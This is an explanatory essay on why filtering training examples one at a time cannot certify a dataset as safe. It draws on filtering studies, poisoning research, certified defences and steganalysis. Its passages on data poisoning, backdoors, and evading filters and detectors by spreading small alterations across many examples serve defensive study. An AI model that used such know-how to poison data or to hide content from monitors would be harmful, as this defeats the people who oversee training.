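# Why checking training examples one at a time cannot certify a dataset as safe

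## What data filters do and what a safety certificate would have to say

Data filtering means removing unwanted material from the text, images or other examples that a developer uses to train an AI model. Developers filter data to remove spam, duplicates and private information and, in the last few years, to stop models from learning hazardous subjects such as the biology behind weapons. Most filters judge one example at a time. A program reads a document, then keeps it or throws it out. This method is inexpensive and has had successes, but approving every document does not guarantee that the dataset is safe to train on, because what a model learns depends on the whole collection as well as on its parts.

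### How a model learns from its data

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer starts with random parameters and trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as good answers to users' questions, so that the model behaves in a particular way.

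Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent case in which the developers trained one teacher for capability and another for safety, then merged the two into a single student. Students can acquire a teacher's dispositions from data that never mentions them, but people usually assume that a student learns little beyond what its teacher's outputs cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* relies on that assumption to explain why Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did well on general tests and badly on hacking. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as a US official has alleged, then its training data contained few answers about advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks them.

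No single document sets the parameters. At each step the training program draws a batch of examples and works out, for each one, the small change in every parameter that would have made its text more probable. It then averages those changes and moves the parameters a little way in the averaged direction. For a batch of n examples, the simplest version of the rule is

θ′ = θ − η · (1/n) · [∇L(x₁, θ) + … + ∇L(xₙ, θ)]

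where θ stands for the current parameters and θ′ for the new ones, L(x, θ) is the model's error on example x, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Real training programs refine this rule but keep the averaging. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, averaged over 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens at every step, and their pretraining ran for 119,209 steps. A regularity too faint to notice in any one sequence can push the parameters the same way thousands of times, while the accidents of individual sequences tend to cancel.

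### The filters in use

A per-example filter is a rule that accepts or rejects each training example based on that example alone. The crudest kind is a word list. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, and treated any document containing two or more of these terms as suspect. The list was broad enough to include "bioinformatics". About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further review.

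A trained classifier is a smaller model that learns from labelled examples of good and bad documents and then scores new ones. The developer picks a threshold and rejects whatever scores above it. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents and, to save money, ran it only on documents the word list had flagged. A developer can also give a general-purpose language model a written policy and ask it whether a document violates it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built such a judge at Anthropic from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found it too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus.

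They also tried a score based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. They trained a "canary" model on hazardous documents and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. Other scores rate a document's quality as training material, which has little to do with safety. Quality filtering may also stop helping as computing budgets grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that raw web text will eventually give better results than filtered text, though for some filters only at around 10³⁰ operations.

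It is harder to find out which filters companies use in practice. The Beam developers list filters for sexual content and personal data. They also list the removal of near-duplicates, which is not strictly a per-example filter because it requires comparing documents with one another. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes an OpenAI statement about filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also quotes Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, who called the big labs "incredibly secretive" on the subject.

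### Two ways to be wrong

A filter makes a false positive when it rejects a harmless document and a false negative when it accepts a harmful one. Suppose a corpus holds a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous, and a filter catches 98% of the hazardous ones (its recall) while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It removes 980 hazardous documents and 49,950 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of its rejections that are correct, is under 2%. The 20 hazardous documents it misses stay in the training data, and nobody knows which they are.

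The word list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a test set where over a third of the documents were hazardous and many of the others were ordinary biology papers. Setting a classifier's threshold more cautiously means it misses fewer hazardous documents but removes more harmless ones. The paper's classifier removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training at a very cautious setting and 2% at a more relaxed one.

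Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested how much a filter's misses matter, using a small model and simple stories in English and Spanish. They tried to keep the model from learning Spanish by filtering, while deliberately letting a known share of the Spanish stories through. The filter's benefit shrank quickly once even a few stories slipped past. Shilov and colleagues also worry that small leaks will matter more for larger models, which need fewer examples to learn something. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, are more hopeful because a poor classifier with a cautious threshold still worked well in their experiments, given enough pretraining compute.

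### What filtering does well

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Their strong filter rejected every document the word list flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining set. They then tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%, where guessing scores 25%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strongly filtered one 24.4%, which is chance level. The strongly filtered model's average on four general benchmarks was half a point lower than the unfiltered model's. Running the filters took less than 1% of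 the training compute.

The ignorance also lasted through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, over ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and filtering lowered accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, with no significant loss elsewhere. Their most useful result may be that a filter's score on labelled documents did not predict its effect on the model. The Claude judge scored best on the labelled test documents, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96 against 0.94 for the fine-tuned classifier. Yet when they added the judge as a second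 stage and pretrained on what it approved, the model's accuracy on the weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages.

In 2026, Rathi and Radford extended these results by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained 99% of the usual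 improvement in predicting the effects of mutations on non-viral proteins, but only 36% on viral ones. But further training easily restored the lost ability, and they conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself.

Even a successful filter can have a limited effect. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that Moonshot had removed hacking-related data from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts. The previous model had scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filter lowered the score, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Hacking draws on the same skills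 as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

### Why these cases suit a filter

In the biology studies, the harmful content is in individual documents. A paper on weapons-relevant virology can be recognised without looking at the rest of the corpus, and removing it removes the facts it contains. For example, when Maiwald and colleagues withheld only some families of viruses from training, a 650-million-parameter protein model got worse mainly on those families and stayed much the same on the others.

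O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety fine-tuning. They guess that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but works poorly for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which a model can show without precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

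Even knowledge is not always confined to documents devoted to it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in documents otherwise in English. A filter meant to remove French would have missed these documents if it judged each one by its main language.

### Lower risk, an empty search and a guarantee

After a filtering run, people can claim that it lowered the risk, that it found nothing, or that it certifies the data as safe, and each claim needs different evidence.

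To show that a filter lowers risk, a developer compares two models, one trained with the filter and one without. The studies above did this, and they provide good evidence that filters lower the risk from hazardous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared pretraining filters among its priorities for biological and chemical security, and this evidence is enough to justify that. But a filter can lower risk and still leave a great deal of it, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows.

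"The filter found nothing" describes a filter and a dataset, not a model. Its value depends on the filter's recall for the particular harm in question. If a filter catches 98% of virology papers, an empty result is good evidence that the data holds few virology papers, but almost no evidence about anything else. Careful human review does not fix this. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the images that attackers had subtly altered to mislead a classifier while leaving the labels correct.

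A certificate is a much stronger thing: a guarantee, under stated assumptions, that every dataset passing the check is safe to train on. Write F(x) = 1 when the filter F accepts example x, A(D) for the model that training method A produces from dataset D, and S for the set of models whose behaviour is acceptable. Then F certifies safety for method A if

for every dataset D: if F(x) = 1 for all x in D, then A(D) is in S.

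Because training involves chance, a realistic version would require only that A(D) be in S with some high probability. Filtering studies test a handful of datasets, mostly built from ordinary web text. The word "every" makes a certificate more demanding, because it must also cover odd datasets and ones that somebody assembled with the filter in mind.

Under this definition, a dataset's safety depends on the model trained on it, regardless of how the examples look. Han and colleagues define the defender's goal the same way. The model trained on the cleaned data must not make the mistake the attacker wanted, its accuracy should stay close to that of a model trained on clean data, and the cleaning should discard few examples.

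A safety certificate would also have to tie safety to a particular training method. In the protein experiments, filtering significantly reduced the ability to predict the effects of viral mutations only in the two largest models, so the effect of the same data depended on model size. Fine-tuning a certified model uses a different method and different data, so the original certificate does not cover the fine-tuned model.

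A certificate would also have to define S, including the conditions of use. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked hazardous knowledge but could still use it when a passage in the prompt supplied it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points to online search tools as a general limit on what training-time measures can guarantee. A certificate that covers only what a model knows unaided would have to say so.

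*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge, in practical settings, from benign data that filters have approved. The restriction to practical settings is important when estimating risk. But a safety certificate must also cover contrived datasets, because a single approved dataset that trains an unacceptable model is enough to refute it.

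## Why a dataset can fail although every example passes

Suppose an employer wants to train a model to screen job applicants and has 1,000 past decisions to train it on, 500 from each of two groups of applicants. All the applicants were borderline, so either decision would have been defensible for any of them. A reviewer who reads the records one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them. But the employer hired 300 people (60%) from one group and only 150 (30%) from the other.

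Some difference would arise by chance even if the employer treated both groups alike. Since the employer hired 45% of all applicants, the standard error of the difference between the two rates (roughly, the size of gap to expect from chance) is

√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. The actual difference is 30 points, about 9.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion billion trials.

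The calculation does not explain the gap, which may reflect a difference between the groups that mattered for the job. A model trained to imitate the decisions will learn the gap either way. If nothing else in the records predicts the outcome, the model with the lowest training error gives an applicant from the first group a 60% chance of a job and an applicant from the second group a 30% chance. The gap is a dataset-level property, meaning a fact about the whole collection, such as a rate or a correlation, that no single example determines. A pooled test, which adds up weak evidence from many examples, detects it immediately.

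A per-example filter cannot detect this unfairness. A fair set of 1,000 decisions, with 225 hires in each group, contains the same four kinds of record as the unfair set: hires and rejections from each of the two groups. A filter that accepts all four kinds passes both datasets. If it removes one kind, it removes those records from the fair dataset as well as the unfair one, and what remains can be just as lopsided. For example, removing the second group's rejections would leave that group with a hiring rate of 100%.

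### The argument in general

Let A be the set of examples that a filter accepts, and let S now be the set of safe datasets. A dataset is safe if the developer's training method produces an acceptable model from it. The argument has three premises.

1. A per-example filter applies one fixed rule to every example, so a dataset of n examples passes exactly when all n belong to A. Mathematicians write Aⁿ for the set of all such datasets, in every combination and proportion, repeats included.
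2. The filter certifies safety only if every dataset in Aⁿ is also in S.
3. What a model learns depends on how often things occur in its training data and on what they occur with, so the same kinds of example can form a safe dataset in one mixture and an unsafe dataset in another.

A filter therefore cannot certify a dataset as safe if it accepts all the ingredients of some unsafe mixture, even if each ingredient is harmless on its own. The wider the range of useful material the filter accepts, the more likely it is to accept all the ingredients of such a mixture.

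Suppose an employer hires everybody in one dataset and nobody in another. Both datasets are fair, since each treats the two groups alike. A per-example filter judges each record on its own, so if it passes both datasets, it must also pass one that combines the first group's records from the first dataset with the second group's records from the second. In that combined dataset, the employer hires 100% of the first group and 0% of the second. No per-example filter can therefore pass every fair dataset and reject every unfair one.

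The first two premises follow from the meanings of "filter" and "certificate", so only the premise about learning needs testing. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested it on image generators in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same model on collections that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to draw out unsafe images. When 96,000 unsafe images made up 1.2% of the training set, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.2% when the same images made up 9.6% of a smaller set. Nobody could have predicted this difference by judging those images one at a time.

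Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the smaller set went over each unsafe image more often. To separate the effect of repetition from that of proportion, Friedrich and colleagues trained on a set with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. The unsafe rate barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%. Proportion does seem to be what matters, at least for this kind of model, but it mattered only on prompts meant to provoke unsafe outputs. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of the outputs were unsafe whatever the mixture.

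Whether a dataset is safe also depends on the model trained on it, as the protein models showed. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen2.5. A filter that uses only the examples would have to produce the same result for both models.

### Attempts to repair the filter

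Dangerous combinations of passing examples may be rare in real datasets, so a guarantee might only need to cover realistic ones. It would then need a definition of "realistic", such as "a random sample of a fair employer's decisions". A per-example filter cannot check whether a dataset fits that definition, so the assurance would have to come from knowledge of the data's source.

A developer could also make the filter stricter, which shrinks A and leaves fewer possible combinations. A strict enough filter will always work, since one that rejects everything never lets an unsafe dataset through, but it may have to remove so much that the remaining data is no longer useful. In the hiring case, a filter that keeps records from both groups can guarantee equal hiring rates only by keeping only hires or only rejections, and a model couldn't learn whom to hire from either.

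Strict filtering does not always throw away useful data. Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that their standard classifier flagged and found no measurable loss of picture quality, but 16.6% of the outputs were still unsafe. They then kept only images that four different classifiers all called safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the pool but reduced the share of unsafe outputs only to 13.6%.

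Part of that remainder comes from the ready-made component the generator used to read prompts, not from the images. Replacing it with one trained for safety cut the unsafe rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. The evidence suggests that the rest comes from the generator's ability to compose unsafe pictures out of individually safe ones. Friedrich and colleagues also fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small collection of attractive images that all four classifiers rated safe, and the unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect that better and more realistic pictures register as unsafe more often. Even if they are right, the model came out worse after fine-tuning on examples that had all passed.

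Even a cleverer judge that knows everything about employment law and the applicant must give a single verdict on a record that could belong equally well to a fair dataset or an unfair one. Greater intelligence can't make up for the missing information about the other 999 records. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that defences that judge samples one at a time are fundamentally limited when companies let customers fine-tune models through their services.

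A judge that remembers earlier examples could keep the two groups' hiring rates close. It could tally hires and rejections for each group and, after the first few dozen records, exclude any record that would push the rates more than five points apart. But its verdict on a record would then depend on the records before it, so it would no longer be a per-example filter, and the datasets that pass would no longer make up all of Aⁿ. It would be auditing the whole dataset in stages. This also works only if somebody knows to count hires by group, since a tally of applicants' ages or degrees could miss the gap completely.

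### Small influences that add up

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, make a more mathematical version of the argument for data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Let J measure how strongly a model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and let ΔJ be the rise in J that the bad examples cause. Li and colleagues assume that the effects of individual examples roughly add up, which is a common approximation, and write

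ΔJ = R + ε · [I(z₁) + I(z₂) + …]

where ε is the fraction of the data that is bad, each z is a pattern that several bad examples share, I(z) is the combined contribution of the examples with that pattern, and R is whatever the approximation leaves out. If R is too small to make the attack succeed by itself, a successful attack needs at least one pattern with a substantial I(z). That quantity depends on how many of the bad examples share the pattern and on how far they push the model in the same direction.

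The effect of a set of examples depends on whether they push the model's parameters in the same direction. Suppose each of 100 examples would move the parameters by one unit if the developer trained on it alone. If they push in unrelated directions, most of the movement cancels, and the average push is only about a tenth of a unit long. If they all push the same way, the average is a full unit long. A filter that measured the size of each push would give the same 100 scores in both cases. The squared length of the average is a sum over all pairs of examples, and 9,900 of its 10,000 terms depend on two different examples.

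Li and colleagues conclude that scores for single examples do not necessarily limit how often a pattern recurs or how strong its combined effect is. Such scores can still catch an attack. In 19 tests on models that learn from pairs of images and texts, a filter that scored how well each image matched its text found 37% of the bad examples on average, with results ranging from none in two tests to all in one. A filter that used a vision-language model to look for inconsistencies within each pair found 47% on average, but it also removed 23% of the good data.

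Li and colleagues propose a method that compares examples across the whole collection, checking, for instance, how often a phrase recurs and whether examples with similar images also have similar texts. On average it found 98% of the bad examples and discarded 5% of the good ones. This is a much better filter, but it cannot certify a dataset as safe either. On collections with no bad examples, it still removed between 5% and 20% of the data. In one test it found 91% of the bad examples, but the attack worked as well as before because the remaining 9% were enough.

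### A certificate for simple classifiers

A per-example filter can limit the joint effect of bad examples if it limits each one's effect and something else limits their number. If no accepted example can add more than b to a model's error, then m of them can add at most m times b. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) uses this idea to build a certificate for linear classifiers. These classifiers sort inputs into two classes according to a weighted sum of their features.

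In their setting, a developer has n clean examples, and an attacker who knows both the clean data and the defence adds εn more. The developer discards every example outside the set A, which they call the "feasible set", and trains on the rest. Their filter used two rules, both based on the average position of each class, written μ(y) for the class with label y and μ(−y) for the other class.

- The sphere rule accepts an example x with label y if it lies close enough to the average of its class: ‖x − μ(y)‖ ≤ r.
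- The slab rule measures distance only along the line that joins the two averages, the direction that best separates the classes: |⟨x − μ(y), μ(y) − μ(−y)⟩| ≤ s.

The thresholds r and s, which can differ by class, determine how much data the developer discards. Once the averages and thresholds are fixed, the rules judge each example separately, so the datasets that satisfy them are exactly the combinations of points in A.

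To cover all those combinations, Steinhardt and colleagues take any classifier θ and compute

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε · (largest loss of θ on any example in A)

The loss measures error. It is zero for examples that the classifier gets right by a comfortable margin and grows as the classifier gets an example more badly wrong. Because losses are added together, an attacker does the most damage to a given θ by submitting the single worst acceptable example εn times. Finding the worst attack on that θ therefore means searching for one point rather than through a vast number of combinations.

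For any θ, U(θ) is also a ceiling on the trained classifier's loss on the clean data. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and bad data combined, so that total is no higher than the total for θ, which is at most U(θ). Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data alone is no higher than the total. The developer can therefore look for the θ that gives the lowest ceiling. For example, suppose some classifier has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data, and its loss on any acceptable example is at most 0.2. An attacker who adds 30% bad data cannot raise the trained classifier's average loss on the clean data above 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08.

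The certificate assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove enough clean data to change the model.

Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% on 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, even with 30% bad data, and at most 10% on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The strongest attack they found reached an error of only 4%. But the same two rules did badly on film reviews, where 3% bad data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, and the averages for favourable and unfavourable reviews were close together. This left a lot of room for harmful examples that satisfied both rules.

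Even the successful certificates cover only the overall error rate on ordinary inputs. They would not rule out a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue.

They also assume that the developer knows the true class averages. In practice, a developer has to estimate them, often from data that may already contain bad examples. Steinhardt and colleagues found that this made little difference on the image datasets while the bad data stayed below about 5%. At 30%, the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish, up from 1% on each. The bad examples had shifted the averages, and with them the region of acceptable examples, so the filter let in examples that it would have rejected if the averages had come from clean data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later showed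 more generally that coordinated bad examples can each look normal to common anomaly detectors. A filter that takes its rule from the dataset uses information about the whole, but it also gives whoever supplied the data some control over the rule. A developer who has reference data that they trust to be normal can avoid this by taking the rule from that data instead.

The last requirement is that the loss be convex. If the loss is pictured as a landscape, where each position is a setting of the model's parameters and height is error, a convex loss is a single bowl. Training that keeps moving downhill therefore ends up at the lowest point, as the argument above requires. A neural network's landscape has many valleys, and bad data could steer training into a poor one. A better θ would still exist, but training would not find it, and U(θ) would no longer be an upper bound. Steinhardt and colleagues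 acknowledged that their bounds do not hold for non-convex losses. They also recommended using the method to compare defences at the design stage, not to guarantee a deployed system, because computing the bound requires the clean data.

### Guarantees for neural networks today

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) reviews the certified defences that researchers have developed since. Some apply to particular learners, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Others use differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. The most popular defences train many models on different parts of the data and take a majority vote. None of the defences it describes does for a large neural network what the 2017 filter did for a linear classifier.

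In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who can change only the labels in a training set and wants the model to misclassify one chosen input. They proved that calculating how many label changes the dataset can withstand is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which are very simple models. No known method does this quickly in every case, so they compute upper and lower bounds instead.

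Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute exact answers by writing all of training as one large optimisation problem. Their models had a single linear layer and were trained on 80 to 320 examples. On a dataset of 100 examples, the solver could identify the worst attack and prove it was the worst within an hour only if the attacker changed five labels or fewer. Their guarantees also assume a fixed starting point and a fixed order of the data.

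Looser methods can handle bigger networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows training step by step and calculates a region that must contain every parameter setting that altered data could produce. If all the models in the region behave acceptably, so will the trained model. But to keep the calculation manageable, the region also has to include settings that altered data couldn't produce, and it can become so large that the guarantee is worthless. On the tiny datasets in the exact study, methods of this type could certify an accuracy of only 0%. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives the first certified guarantees for text generated by language models, but its method splits the data among many models and takes a vote, without relying on a filter.

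These newer certificates also differ from a filter's certificate in what they guarantee, which is that a limited number of changes to a particular dataset would have a limited effect on the model. They do not establish that the dataset was safe to begin with. A hiring model certified against changes to any ten records could still favour one group by two to one, because it would learn to do so from the other 990.

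## Weak evidence pooled over many examples

None of the 1,000 records was suspicious alone, but a pooled test exposed the hiring gap because they all bore on the same question. Researchers in steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, have worked out in detail what such tests can and cannot find. Steganography hides a message in an ordinary file, such as a photograph, through changes too small to notice. The examiner only has to show that there is a message, not read it. A developer who suspects that a dataset contains bad examples is in much the same position.

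Most steganography detectors examine one file at a time. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) calls such a detector "memoryless". Like a filter that checks training examples one at a time, it passes any set of files that are each acceptable on their own.

### Measuring the evidence in a file

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated detection as a choice between two hypotheses: the file came from the distribution of normal files, or it came from the distribution of altered ones. Cachin measured a hiding method's security by the relative entropy between the two. If P(x) is the probability of file x among normal files and Q(x) its probability among altered ones, the relative entropy is

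D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible file. The logarithm measures how strongly the sight of x favours "normal" over "altered", and D is the average of that evidence when the file really is normal. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and nobody can do better than guess.

The relative entropy D limits every detector, because no calculation on a file can create evidence that the file doesn't contain. For example, a detector that never flags a normal file must miss at least a fraction e^(−D) of the altered ones. If D is 0.1, it misses at least 90% of them. If D is 10, the minimum falls to about 1 in 22,000. Relative entropy adds across independent files, so n files with D each have a total of nD. A value of D far too small to help with one file can therefore be enough to tell whether a large collection has been altered.

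Suppose a developer gives every training example a score, such as a measure of how formal its language is, and the scores in normal data have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then alters 100,000 examples so that each scores 0.02 higher. A developer who has to judge from one score whether an example was altered will be right at most 50.4% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. But the average of 100,000 independent scores has a standard error of 1/√100,000, or about 0.0032. The shift of 0.02 is therefore 6.3 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large less than once in a billion trials. Watermark detectors use the same arithmetic on the words of a text.

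### Pooled steganalysis

Ker (2006), in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, imagined a criminal who splits a secret document into small pieces and hides them in some of the many photographs on a computer. Spreading a message over many files in this way is called batch steganography. The police seize the computer and run a detector on every picture. Even good detectors have fairly high false-alarm rates, so the police will get many alarms whether or not the owner has hidden anything. Ker proposed pooled steganalysis, which combines the scores of all the pictures into a single verdict on the collection.

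To test the idea, Ker used 14,000 greyscale photographs and a crude hiding method that overwrites the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness. The detector estimated how much of a picture's capacity held hidden data. Its estimate for a single picture was too unreliable to convict anyone. Even with completely filled pictures, a detector set to catch half of them would wrongly flag about 1 in 5,000 normal pictures.

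Pooling evidence across pictures worked much better. When hidden data took up 1% of a collection's total capacity, detection was poor with 10 pictures but improved rapidly as the collection grew. At 0.3% of capacity, detection was poor with 100 pictures, and at 0.1% it was poor with 1,000 but reliable with 4,000. In all three poor cases, the number of pictures multiplied by the square of the hidden fraction is about 0.001. If a hider cuts the hidden fraction to a tenth of its size, the examiner therefore needs about 100 times as many pictures to detect it equally well.

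Scores can be combined in several ways, and the best one depends on how the hider has spread the message. Ker's simplest test counted how many scores were above zero, which discards most of the information in them. Averaging the scores generally did best on collections of the sizes Ker tried. Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019) report in *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* that averaging is also the usual choice when the examiner does not know the hider's pattern. They trained a program on collections that followed six known patterns to learn how to weight the scores. It beat both the average and the maximum score, and came close to a program that knew which pattern the hider had used. Similarly, a developer who has some idea of how bad examples might be spread through a dataset can design a better test than one who has none.

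### The square root law

Ker's results suggest that the evidence grows with the number of files and with the square of the fraction altered. The square comes from how a small amount of contamination changes a distribution.

Let P now be the distribution of normal elements, which could be pixels, photographs or training examples, and let G be the distribution of altered ones. If somebody alters a fraction p of the elements, the collection follows the mixture (1 − p)P + pG. Write u(x) = G(x)/P(x) − 1 for how much more common x is among altered elements than among normal ones. The mixture then gives x a probability 1 + p·u(x) times its normal one, and the relative entropy for each element is

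D = −Σ P(x) · log(1 + p·u(x))

When p is small, log(1 + pu) is close to pu − p²u²/2, which splits D into two sums:

D ≈ −p · Σ P(x)u(x) + (p²/2) · Σ P(x)u(x)²

The first sum is zero. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so altered elements can make some values more common only by making others rarer, and on average the two effects cancel. Only the second sum is left. Its usual name is χ² (chi-squared), and it measures how unlike normal elements the altered ones are:

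χ² = Σ (G(x) − P(x))²/P(x)

For n independent elements, the total evidence is therefore about n·p²·χ²/2. To keep it below a fixed level as n grows, the hider must keep p below a constant divided by √n. The number of elements the hider can safely alter, np, then grows no faster than √n, which is known as the square root law.

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves the law for a simple case, in which a file is a string of independent binary digits and altered digits are ones at a different rate from normal digits. Suppose that a file has a million digits, and that 50% of normal digits and 60% of altered digits are ones. Altering 1,000 digits adds about 100 ones. The number of ones in a normal file varies by chance with a standard deviation of 500, so nobody would notice. Altering 30,000 digits adds about 3,000 ones, or six standard deviations, which would expose the hider.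 In a file 100 times as large, the standard deviation is 5,000, so the hider can alter 10,000 digits at the same risk as 1,000 in the smaller file, and the message can be only ten times as long.

Ker proves both halves of the law. Some detector approaches perfect accuracy if the number of altered digits grows faster than √n, and every detector approaches the accuracy of guessing if it grows more slowly.

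Independent digits are a poor model of a photograph, and researchers have since relaxed that assumption. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the law to files in which each element depends on the one before it. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) adapts the results for collections to single files and tests them with three real hiding methods. In *The square root law of steganography*, Ker (2017) distinguishes the theorem from the rule of thumb and calls the rule a robust guide.

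The exponent of one half is less certain. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) measured how much data a hider could spread over up to 4,096 photographs while holding the examiner's error rate at 20%. When both sides used the same detector, the amount typically grew as about the 0.8th power of the number of pictures, so 100 times as many pictures could hold about 40 times as much data. They attribute this to a sizeable minority of pictures in which hiding data barely changes the detector's output. For those pictures χ² is close to zero, so pooling them adds almost no evidence. The growth was generally slower when the examiner's detector differed from the hider's, even if the examiner's was worse, which is a reason for defenders to keep some of their tests secret.

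Someone who poisons training data is trying to change the model rather than transmit a message, and needs enough bad examples to do so. If that number grows in proportion to the dataset size n, the poisoned fraction p stays the same, the evidence grows with n, and a pooled test will eventually detect the poisoning. If a fixed number k is enough regardless of the dataset's size, then p is k/n and the evidence is proportional to k²/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

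### Matching the normal distribution exactly

The square root law assumes that altered elements differ from normal ones on average. If a hider can reproduce the normal distribution exactly, χ² is zero and there is no evidence to pool. Ker notes that the amount that can be hidden safely then grows in proportion to the space available. Cachin proved that such methods exist if the distribution of normal files meets certain conditions. But the hider would have to know that distribution exactly, and Filler and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone ever will for photographs and other complicated media.

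A data poisoner gains nothing by imitating clean data exactly. If a contaminated dataset has the same distribution as a clean one, models trained on either will also have the same distribution, because training is a calculation on the data. To do harm, the bad examples have to differ from normal data in some way that affects training, but they need to match it only in the ways that the defender measures. A contaminated dataset can therefore have the same formality scores as a clean one and still differ greatly in something else.

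### When the detector is wrong about normal data

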